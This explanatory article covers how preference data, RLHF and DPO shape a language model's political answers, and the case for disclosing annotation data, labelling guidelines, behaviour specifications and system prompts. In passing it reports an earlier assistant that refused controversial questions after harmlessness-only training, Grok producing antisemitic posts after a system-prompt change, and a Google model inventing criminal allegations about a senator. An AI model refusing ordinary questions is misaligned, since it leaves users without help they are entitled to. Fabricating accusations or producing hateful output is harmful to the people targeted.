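# Disclosing preference-training and fine-tuning data, and the political bias of AI models

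## How preference data and fine-tuning shape what a model says

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pre-training. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They show it example answers to imitate, collect judgments about which of its answers are better, and adjust it to give more of the better kind. Post-training also affects how the assistant answers questions about abortion, immigration and taxes, whether or not anyone intends it. A consistent lean in those answers is one of the things people mean by political bias in AI.

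Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, calls the collection of human judgments one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. This has led to a continuing argument over whether developers ought to disclose the data, the behaviour they were aiming for, or the results of tests for bias. What each of these would reveal depends on how the training works, which is easiest to see by following one question, "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", from start to finish.

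### From predicting text to answering questions

The pre-training corpus contains economists' papers on the minimum wage, union leaflets, newspaper columns and many forum arguments. Asked about the minimum wage, a model fresh from pre-training continues the text in a plausible way, such as with an essay in favour, an essay against, or three more exam questions. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations rather than holding a single position. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why developers train the model further. A model should know about a misconception that half the public believes, but it should not assert that misconception in half its answers. Developers can train it to give the correct answer in that case, but the minimum wage is partly a question of fact and partly one of what matters more, so somebody has to choose which answers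 to train the model to give.

In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this stage used about 13,000 training prompts, and that contractors wrote most of the prompts as well as the answers. If an answer they write about the minimum wage lays out the evidence on jobs and incomes without recommending anything, the model learns to respond that way, and may well do the same when asked about rent control.

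Developers now build most fine-tuning sets synthetically, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*. They start with good prompts, have a strong model write variations, and have the same model or another one answer them. About a million prompts is enough for an excellent result. The example answer on the minimum wage may therefore come from an earlier model, and the new model learns to imitate any slant in that answer.

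The next step is to collect preferences. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid to judge them, says which is better. For example, the annotator might choose between answer A, which sets out the case for and against a higher minimum wage, and answer B, which recommends raising it. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The method relies on people finding it easier to judge an answer than to write one. However, the annotator's choice only records how the answers compare. If both recommend raising the minimum wage, the choice doesn't show whether recommending it was a good idea.

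### From judgments to a score, and from a score to a model

A developer cannot ask an annotator about every answer the model might ever give, so the judgments go into training a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The usual link between scores and judgments is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is one half. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%. Only the gap affects this probability, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators choose the balanced answer over the recommendation 73% of the time, the fitted gap is about 1. A panel with different politics or different instructions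 would produce a different gap.

The score compresses many influences into one number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's own psychology and culture and the effect of how the comparison was framed. Answer A may have won because the annotator distrusts chatbots that give policy advice, or because B was badly written, and the score does not separate the two. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that developers have nonetheless historically neither released reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, although finished language models face heavy testing inside and outside the companies.

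In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward higher scores. Left alone, this would drive the model into odd corners where the reward model's scores are no longer reliable, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training seeks the model π that maximises

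average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the starting model (normally the one from supervised fine-tuning), and KL a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate:

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

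An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β); Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a political question, A and B, that it starts out giving each half the time, and that A's score is 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same split as among the annotators. With β = 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1, so users will almost never see B, even though more than a quarter of the judgments favoured it. The result also depends on the starting model. If the model gave A only 1% of the time before training, the same preference data with β = 0.5 would raise that to about 7%. Real models choose among vastly more answers and training only approximates the solution, but preference data alone still do not determine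 what a model will say. An outsider who wanted to predict it would also need the starting model and β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above so that the score appears in terms of the two language models:

r(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

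Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the Z(x) term, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The resulting formula for the annotators' choices contains only the new model, the starting model and β, and a developer can train on it directly. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the approach with much simpler implementation and more stable training. Anyone who wants to inspect the process has no separate reward model to ask for, only the comparisons and the model before and after training.

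The judge can also be an AI model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. They then showed a model two answers and a principle, asked which answer was better, and trained a preference model on its choices. This produced 182,831 AI judgments about harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness. They argued for the method partly on grounds of transparency. Tens of thousands of human labels, even public ones, "do not shed much light on AI training objectives", because nobody can take in so many, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. That is a fair argument against releasing only the raw data, but principles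 also leave some decisions unexplained. A principle that calls for the fairer answer on the minimum wage still leaves the judging model to determine what is fair, and Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure decisions.

Anthropic applies a related method, character training, to politics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards the model for answers closer to a set of written character traits. One trait is trying to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) still describes character training as the company's method. Lambert notes that the split between human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

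### The decisions people make along the way

At every step of this somebody made a choice, and InstructGPT is a good place to see how ordinary the choices look.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying early versions of the model on an OpenAI test page. OpenAI had admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Annotators marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as requests for opinionated content. If a developer's prompts never cover wages, the model's answers about wages are generalised from other topics.

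OpenAI then hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as annotators. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on how good answers were and on which texts were sensitive, a category that included political content, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. This screening is a sensible way to get consistent work, but it also selects for people who see political sensitivity roughly as the researchers do. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

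Annotation guidelines define what counts as a "better" response. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this is partly why the model hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Bai and colleagues describe a similar effect in Anthropic's earlier work, where they had asked workers simply to pick the more harmless answer. This probably rewarded evasion, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. Although neither instruction mentions politics, either could determine whether a model engages with a question about the minimum wage at all.

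Preference data can hide disagreement among annotators. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons went to only one of them. A single judgment looks the same in the data whether everyone would have shared it or half would have objected. The answer options also affect what the data records. Some developers let annotators declare a tie, but an early Anthropic scale had eight points and no middle, so an annotator who found two answers on wages equally fair still had to pick one.

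Developers also filter the data. OpenAI removed near-duplicate prompts, allowed at most 200 per user and screened out personal information. Lambert describes commercial data contracts in which teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. If contested political comparisons look like noise, a quality filter could remove them too.

The last decision is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that is not part of the training data. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai includes instructions on political balance, and Anthropic found that the prompt can substantially change the answers. Businesses that build on the same model need not follow those standards, so two products running it can treat the same question about the minimum wage differently.

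### Four things called ideological bias

People who call a model ideologically biased may be making any of four complaints, and a model can have one of these problems without the others.

One form of political bias is a lean in the opinions a model states. For example, a model may say that the government should raise the minimum wage and answer other questions in the same direction. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a test that Stanford researchers built to compare models' leanings with public opinion polls. A lean exists only relative to some group of people, so a useful disclosure gives both the model's answers and the population they are compared with. Explaining the lean also requires information about who the annotators were and which responses they chose.

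A model that never voices an opinion can still treat users unequally. For example, it might write three careful paragraphs for someone who asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, but only bullet points for someone who asks for an essay against it. Anthropic uses "even-handedness" to mean answering requests from opposing sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds subtler cases, such as putting a user's phrasing in scare quotes. Each essay may look good by itself, so a single preference record will not show the unequal treatment. The disclosure therefore has to consist of paired requests, both answers and the scoring rule.

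A model can give one-sided coverage in a single answer to a neutral question, for example by reporting the research that found gains in income and omitting the research that found lost jobs. OpenAI counts this as bias where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for one side. Applying that definition requires someone to decide whether a claim about lost jobs is a legitimate viewpoint, a finding or a mistake, and two honest people may score the same answer differently because they decide this differently. Readers would therefore learn little from a score published without those decisions. Disclosure should include the guideline that annotators, or the language model grading the answers, use to determine which questions have more than one legitimate side.

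To accuse a developer of deliberately steering a model is to make a claim about intent. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Test results cannot establish intent, because an unplanned quirk of the annotator pool can tilt answers just as far as an order from management. Evidence of intent is found in the developer's system prompts, principles for AI judges, annotation guidelines and published specifications of how the model should behave. Even with these documents, a reader has to take their connection to the finished model on trust. Lambert calls this the "unaudited gap" between what a company specifies, the data it collects and how the model behaves.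 The traits Anthropic trains on are also a form of steering, toward balance, and a developer who wanted a partisan model could train on partisan traits in the same way.

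## The view that the data and the labelling process should be published

A model's recommendation to raise the minimum wage could come from its annotators, their guidelines, a quality filter or the example answers. A user cannot tell which from reading the answer, and a researcher cannot tell even from ten thousand such answers. The right fix depends on the cause, and could be a broader panel of annotators, a new guideline, a less strict filter or different example answers.

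People who want developers to publish the data and the labelling process argue that outsiders cannot trace a model's behaviour to its causes without seeing what the developer trained it on and who judged its outputs. Lambert calls the link from specification to data to behaviour unaudited, and lists questions that remain unanswered while the data stay private. He asks whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, whether judgments made at work match what ordinary users want, and whether disagreement between annotators is noise or information.

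The argument for publication also applies to people who care only about test results. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argue that outsiders need information about training data to put a model's test scores in context. If a developer trained a model on questions much like those in a test of political balance, the model could get an excellent score without being balanced on other questions. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

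### From datasheets to disclosure lists

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, which come with a sheet giving their characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper lists questions for the makers of any dataset about why it exists, what it contains, how they collected it, who did the work and how much those workers were paid.

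Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, asked for a description of the annotators as well as of the people whose language the data contain, because annotators' backgrounds affect how they read a text. The characteristics they list include age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, but not political views, which a disclosure meant to explain political slant would have to add.

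Both proposals suit a dataset that one group hands to another. Most preference data never leaves the company that paid for it, so outsiders have to ask developers to document it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what can go wrong with the method, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to disclose how they select and train annotators and how they pick the examples to be judged. They also wanted developers to disclose what kind of feedback they collect, how they check its quality and how they treat disagreement when they fit the reward model.

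### What a full disclosure would contain

A full record would begin with where the prompts came from and how many touch on contested political questions. It would also cover how the preferences were gathered, because pooling different kinds of judgment hides whose preferences they are. Lambert shows that companies and researchers use several methods, including research tools for paid workers, pairs of answers shown to ChatGPT users, a public leaderboard, and simple up or down votes. A contractor has read pages of guidelines and wants to keep the job, while a ChatGPT user choosing between two answers has read none and may be anyone.

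For each comparison, the record would give both answers, the models that wrote them, the scale the annotator used and what the developer kept for training. Lambert explains that almost everyone reduces graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting data is the same whether an annotator slightly or strongly preferred the balanced answer on the minimum wage.

Developers should publish their labelling guidelines along with any revisions. Lambert writes that buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that people outside the lab normally never see them. A contract usually starts with a trial period in which the goals and methods narrow, so the first and last batches may follow different rules. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, publishes a reporting template with other useful questions: how the developer will test the instructions,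 whether workers will get examples of correctly and incorrectly completed tasks, and how they can contest rejected work. The examples may reveal more than the rules, because "be balanced" could mean almost anything without an example of a balanced answer on, say, rent control. It also matters whether workers can contest a rejection, because those who cannot have a good reason to give the answers they think the company wants.

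The record would then describe how the developer or its vendor recruited and screened the annotators, where they live, what they earn, and their demographics, including their politics. Pay is included partly because it affects who takes the work and how long they can spend on each judgment.

On this view, the developer should also publish the agreement rate, preferably by topic, and the rule for handling disagreement. Suppose 60% of a pool of annotators prefer a balanced answer (A) to a recommendation (B), and the developer asks three annotators chosen at random from the pool about each such pair. There are at least three defensible ways to use their votes.

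- Train on every vote. A wins 60% of the time.
- Train on the majority choice. A wins 64.8% of the time, since 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.
- Drop every pair on which the three disagreed. A wins 77.1% of those that remain, since 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.771.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the difference. If a model starts out giving each answer half the time, and β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.5, the formulas in the previous section imply that the trained model will give A 69%, 77% or 92% of the time, depending on the labelling rule. The annotators, their opinions and the answers are identical in all three cases. An outsider who had only the finished "chosen" and "rejected" labels could not tell which rule had produced them.

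The remaining two fields cover filtering and AI-supplied labels. For filtering, the developer would report what it removed, why, and the removal rates for political material and for everything else. For labels, it would report the share that an AI model supplied, the model's name, and the principles or guidelines the model used.

Here is a short record for an invented dataset called Lantern.

| Field | Entry |
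|---|---|
| Prompts | 40,000: 70% from consenting users, 20% by staff, 10% by a model; 1,200 on contested political questions |
| Comparisons | Two answers per prompt, both from the developer's previous model; six-point scale without a tie; only "chosen" and "rejected" kept |
| Guidelines | Version 4, published with versions 1 to 3; version 3 added "do not reward an answer for agreeing with you" |
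| Recruitment | 212 annotators through two vendors; each matched staff judgments on at least 70% of 50 test items |
| Location and pay | Philippines 106, at $7 an hour; Kenya 53, at $5; United States 53, at $22 |
| Politics | Voluntary question, answered by 32 of the US annotators: 17 lean Democratic, 6 Republican, 9 neither |
| Agreement | 74% overall; 61% on political prompts |
| Disagreement | Three judgments per political pair, one for all others; majority choice kept |
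| Filtering | 3,600 pairs removed as unclear, 300 of them political |
| AI-generated labels | 22,000 of 40,000, from a named model using version 4 of the guidelines; none on political prompts |

A critic who suspected the model of leaning left would find several details to investigate. The filter removed 25% of the political pairs but only 9% of all pairs, and the critic could ask to see the 300 political pairs it removed. The screening test rewarded agreement with staff, so the staff's politics matter too. Few of the annotators were Republicans, though three-quarters live outside the United States, where American party labels hardly apply. These details don't prove that Lantern would bias a model, but they let the critic ask specific questions that the developer can answer.

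### What companies disclose now

Developers disclose far less than this view calls for. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major developers since 2023, and its 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time.

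That fall exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and deliberately made several others stricter. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time, and fewer companies cooperated. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and some withdrew information they had once disclosed. Meta, for example, no longer disclosed its instructions for creating data by 2025.

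Three of the indicators directly concern annotation. To earn the point for "New human-generated data sources", a developer must name the five largest sources, by volume, of data that people produced specifically for the model. A source can be an in-house team or a vendor such as Scale AI. For "Instructions for data generation", the developer must disclose what it told each of those sources to do. For "Data laborer practices", it must give the workers' pay in currency, name any country with at least a quarter of the workers and describe any protections they have. It can also earn this last point by stating that it does not know.

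| Company | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Described an in-house team, its tasks and its salaries |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported no new human-generated data |
| Writer | No | Yes | Yes | Summarised its instructions; said it did not know the labour practices |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Disclosed nothing on any of the three |
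| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | No | No | No | Earned no points for data acquisition at all |

The other six companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Meta) each scored two to four out of twelve points for data acquisition, the group that includes these three indicators.

Some of the passing scores rest on little disclosure. The most informative of these cases is Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*. AI21 employs its annotators in Israel, at $60,000 to $150,000 a year, and tells them to rate answers for several kinds of bias, including political bias. Annotators who rate an answer poorly also write a better one for later training. Developers rarely state publicly that their annotators look for political bias. But as the scorers noted, AI21 described its instructions instead of supplying them, so readers cannot know what its annotators count as political bias. Annotators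 who all live in one country might also recognise some political slants much more readily than others.

IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM passed the three annotation indicators by saying it had acquired no new human-generated data, so it had no instructions or workers to describe. But its models still depend on other people's judgments, because IBM generated training data with several existing models, including two of Mistral's Mixtral models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, partly to teach harmlessness and instruction-following. The preferences of those companies' annotators, and those written into their guidelines, could pass into IBM's data. Outsiders could not trace these preferences far, because Mistral scored zero on every indicator about how it built its 2025 flagship model and Microsoft declined to take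 part. IBM did at least name the models it used, which many developers do not.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, trained on 20 million preference pairs. The company said that annotators ranked answers by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted, and that its instructions stressed neutrality. Asked about the annotators' pay and location, it replied that it was not aware of the practices of the third parties whose employees had produced the data. Oddly, it still received the point. Wan and colleagues decided to give credit for such answers after talking to companies, to find out who holds the missing information. This is reasonable in an index of candour, but it means that a "yes" in the labour column can come from a developer that does not know who judged its model.

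### What is already public

Researchers can still study some preference data. In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, which contains about 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each record includes a chosen conversation and a rejected one, but no information about the person who chose. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages for OpenAssistant, a 2023 public project. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 contains over 40,000 human comparisons under a licence that lets companies use them. The Allen Institute for AI published all the post-training data for its OLMo 3 models. A later section discusses the political content of that data.

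This seems to contradict Lambert's statement in his textbook that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. In his lecture, Lambert says that "very few" do, and that the best examples are the HelpSteer datasets, which NVIDIA used for its open Nemotron models. The difference between "none" and "very few" probably depends on how much documentation counts as full. His standard requires human judgments, the method of collecting them, and an open model trained on them, and most public releases lack at least one of these. HH-RLHF has human judgments, but Anthropic has not opened the models it trained on them. OLMo 3 is an open model with open data, but its makers built its preference pairs largely by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, so few human judges were involved.

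Published labelling guidelines are even rarer. In 2022, OpenAI released the full labelling instructions for InstructGPT, one of the first public examples. The company later deleted them, but they remain available because Lambert recovered a copy and posted it on his own site.

### Objections, field by field

Companies give several reasons for keeping all this private, and the reasons apply to some fields much more than to others.

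The most common objection is trade secrecy. Wan and colleagues report that for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that it was withholding it to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. The objection is serious for the comparisons themselves, because a rival using direct preference optimisation could download a set and train on it the same day. Lambert puts a typical multi-batch contract for human data at around $500,000, and buyers discard much of the early batches, so a developer that published its final set would be giving away the useful part of what it paid for. The developer may also lack the right to publish the data, because contracts with data vendors often restrict release.

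The objection is much weaker for the other fields. Nobody can train a model on an agreement rate, a pay scale or a rule for settling split votes. Guidelines fall in between, because a competitor could give them to its own vendor but would still have to pay for the judgments. Wan and colleagues also point out that companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts. In most large groups of indicators about how companies build their models, one company earned almost every point and another earned none, which they take as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. That seems right for fields like pay scales, but it is less convincing for the comparisons, because IBM, the top scorer, had no new human comparisons to disclose.

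Google also raised the concern that disclosing training data and its sources would help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. This concern is sensible for web pages, but attackers cannot alter comparisons that a contractor finished last year. They could influence votes collected in a live product, and a developer that announced it was learning political balance from users' votes would encourage partisans to vote. The developer could instead wait until it has collected the votes to disclose what share of its data they make up.

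Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because it applies to the annotators' politics, the information that matters most here. Only about three of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were American. Breaking those three down by party would come close to publishing the politics of contractors whom colleagues could identify. Pseudonyms would not help much, because a person's judgments on abortion, guns and immigration reveal their politics even without a survey. The usual remedy is to publish only totals and suppress small groups, but in Lantern this would hide the count of six Republicans, the number a critic would most want. Larger panels would ease the problem, as would letting an auditor see the detailed figures in confidence.

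Disclosure also takes staff time. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy to write a report. The index team allowed four weeks for reports on all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request, which is a modest burden for a large developer. Reconstructing facts that nobody recorded is harder, and Writer's answer about labour practices suggests that this will often be the main difficulty. A developer that wanted to disclose who its annotators were would need contracts, agreed before the work began, that required vendors to keep this information.

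### Partial disclosure

Most replies to these objections propose something short of full publication. The mildest proposal is an aggregate summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, of a kind that EU law requires, describes the text used as more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) of public data, partners' data, synthetic data and "human-generated text". Summaries like this are of little use for studying political slant, because they describe data in proportion to its volume. Writer reported 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning text against 4 trillion for pre-training, or 2%, so such a summary would barely cover the material most directly meant to shape how a model answers. A useful summary would cover post-training separately and give the Lantern fields as totals.

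Another option is to publish the guidelines but not the data. Guidelines contain no personal information and are short enough to read, whereas Anthropic's researchers pointed out that the labels are too numerous to read. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to read Writer's 20 million pairs. Readers could not tell from the guidelines alone whether annotators had followed them. Publishing agreement rates by topic as well would help and take little extra work, because a low rate on immigration, for example, would suggest that the instructions had left the matter to the annotators' own judgment.

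Vetted auditors could examine data that is withheld from the public, and there are precedents. IBM let an outside firm, Schellman, examine its training data for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. No other company in the index named an independent party with direct access to its data. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, assessed a site in the Philippines run by the annotation company Appen, using a company-wide survey, 14 in-depth interviews with workers and evidence from managers, and gave Appen 4 out of 10. Neither assessment concerned political bias, but a visit like Fairwork's could establish who judges political answers and what their supervisors tell them, without naming anyone. The public would have to trust the auditor, and in a political dispute people will also want to know the auditor's politics.

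The last proposal is to open the reward model. An auditor could submit two essays of equal quality, one for raising the minimum wage and one against, and read off the scores. Repeating this over many topics would show which side the scores favour, and no annotator's record would leave the company. For a model trained with direct preference optimisation, the formula in the previous section supplies a substitute for those scores. For two answers to the same prompt, the gap in score is

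β × [log(π_new(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π_new(B) / π_ref(B))]

so an auditor who can obtain the probabilities that the model gives to each answer before and after training can calculate it, up to the constant β. This is a cheap request compared with the release of millions of comparisons, and it avoids most of the privacy problem. It measures what training rewarded, though, and an auditor who found a lean would still need the guidelines and the annotator records to work out where it came from.

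## The view that intended behaviour should be published

An auditor who finds that a reward model favours essays arguing for a higher minimum wage has learned what training rewarded, but not whether the developer intended it. Some people think the public needs to know the developer's intentions more than it needs to see millions of preference comparisons. They ask developers to publish a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, including on contested political questions.

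Supporters mainly argue that a published specification lets people tell mistakes from decisions. Suppose a chatbot recommends raising the minimum wage. If its developer has published a rule against taking sides, the answer is a mistake that users can report. If the published rule favours giving recommendations, the developer intended the answer, and people who dislike it can criticise the rule or choose another product. Without a published rule, the developer can call any embarrassing answer a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as a reason for publishing: a public target "helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Preference data cannot show what the developer intended, because a dataset in which annotators chose the balanced answer 60% of the time does not record what percentage the developer wanted.

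### A proposal to make specifications compulsory

*AI Transparency*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, calls on Congress to require specifications of intended behaviour from the largest developers. It opens with an example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator drew the American Founding Fathers as Black women. Google apologised and replaced the model within three weeks. The institute argues that the public noticed only because the pictures contradicted well-known history, and that nobody has a comparable reference for checking answers about policy.

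Each specification would have to contain:

- the objectives of training, the values the developer intends and the behaviour it is aiming for
- the developer's approach to aligning the model with those values, including its policies for different categories of content
- known limitations and areas of uncertainty
- the changes made in post-training that shape the model's answers and values

The institute also wants developers to publish evaluation results and security incidents, and it suggests that federal purchasing rules could encourage all this alongside a statute. Its summary says companies should disclose training data sources, but its detailed recommendations would not require this.

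Under this proposal companies, not the government, would still choose a model's politics, but the public should, in the institute's words, "know where the dial is set". Consumers who disliked the setting could switch to another product. Plaintiffs in defamation or negligence cases could show that a company's safeguards fell below what its competitors had disclosed, which would give every company a reason to improve.

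At present, evidence of the political leaning a company wants its model to have can be very thin. The institute cites an exchange from April 2025 as proof of deliberate bias. After ChatGPT had come up in an argument over President Trump's tariffs, the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer its model toward "better policies", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked him for the "feature request". The exchange reads like a joke, but its tone alone won't reassure a suspicious reader.

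To choose between models, consumers need several specifications to compare. Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published one. This shortage is a good argument for legally requiring companies to publish their specifications. The requirement would not necessarily make models more balanced, since some customers want a model that shares their politics and could use the specifications to find one. The institute can accept that outcome, because it argues for publication on the grounds that customers should be able to make an informed choice.

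Courts seem less promising as a remedy for political slant. They suit a case like that of Senator Marsha Blackburn, about whom a Google model invented criminal allegations. But a person who receives a one-sided summary of minimum-wage research has probably suffered no injury a court would recognise.

### One question under several sets of rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the model to give context on moral questions "without taking a stance", unless a user or a business building on the model asks otherwise. By default, the model should not say whether euthanasia ought to be legal, but it should state plainly that slavery is wrong, because fundamental violations of human rights are an exception. It may not refuse to discuss a polarising topic in order to stay neutral, because OpenAI regards such a refusal as "itself a form of agenda".

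OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two updates to the document since that October 2025 version. They mention no change to the rules on objectivity, although the August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which many political questions contain. A dated record like this is useful because companies reword their promises. In January 2025, OpenAI cut the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). A spokesperson said the company was streamlining the paper and pointed to the Model Spec.

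Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) models Claude's reticence on that of professionals who deal with the public. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions". Anthropic has separately published some of the character traits it has rewarded in training since early 2024. The three texts give different instructions when applied to the minimum wage.

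| Request | Model Spec | Constitution | Character traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government raise it? | Strongest arguments for each side, in proportion to "acceptance and evidential support" | Balanced information | Different perspectives, with no side taken |
| What do you think yourself? | May reply that it has no opinions | Unclear: discourages only "unsolicited" opinions | No personal opinion |
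| Write a campaign leaflet for raising it | Generally yes | Generally yes: "the best case for most viewpoints" | No, if the text could serve as a political ad or propaganda |
| A business wants one-sided answers in its own product | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Not covered |

The second row shows that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about honesty. OpenAI's example of a good reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic allows Claude to withhold an opinion, but it classes "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy" as a breach of honesty. In OpenAI's other sample reply, the model says it believes affirmative action is "a complex topic" and then gives both sides, which comes close to what Anthropic warns against.

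Anthropic's own texts are also inconsistent. One trait has the model discuss abortion, gun control and immigration "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides", even if the user asks for an opinion, while the constitution restricts only unsolicited opinions. Anthropic describes the published traits as examples and says it revises them regularly, so a reader cannot tell which rule governs a particular version of Claude.

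OpenAI's rule on proportion is harder to apply than it looks because OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts. Economists and voters, for example, may rank the arguments about minimum wages quite differently. Still, a critic can point to the exact words in the rule that need fixing, which nobody could do with a set of preference comparisons.

Publication also exposes a company to criticism of its aims. One of the traits Anthropic trains Claude to have is respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* took this as a sign that the company was adjusting Claude to current political demands in the United States. By Anthropic's dates, training on the traits began about a year before President Trump returned to office. This makes that reading less likely but does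 not rule it out, because the company chose which traits to publish and when.

### Published system prompts

Some developers also publish their system prompts, which are more concrete than specifications. xAI publishes the prompts for its model, Grok, and in July 2025 they showed that a sentence or two can change a model's answers considerably. The company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, as Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times tested Grok as the instructions changed. By 11 July, according to The Decoder, Grok's answers had moved further right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The new wording explains the direction of the change well. The answers that did not change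 probably depend more on training, which the prompt does not reveal.

Grok made antisemitic posts after it was given the new instructions, PolitiFact reported. xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history, and that the company updated the public copy by hand. Anyone who used that copy to explain the posts would have missed the sentence xAI blamed.

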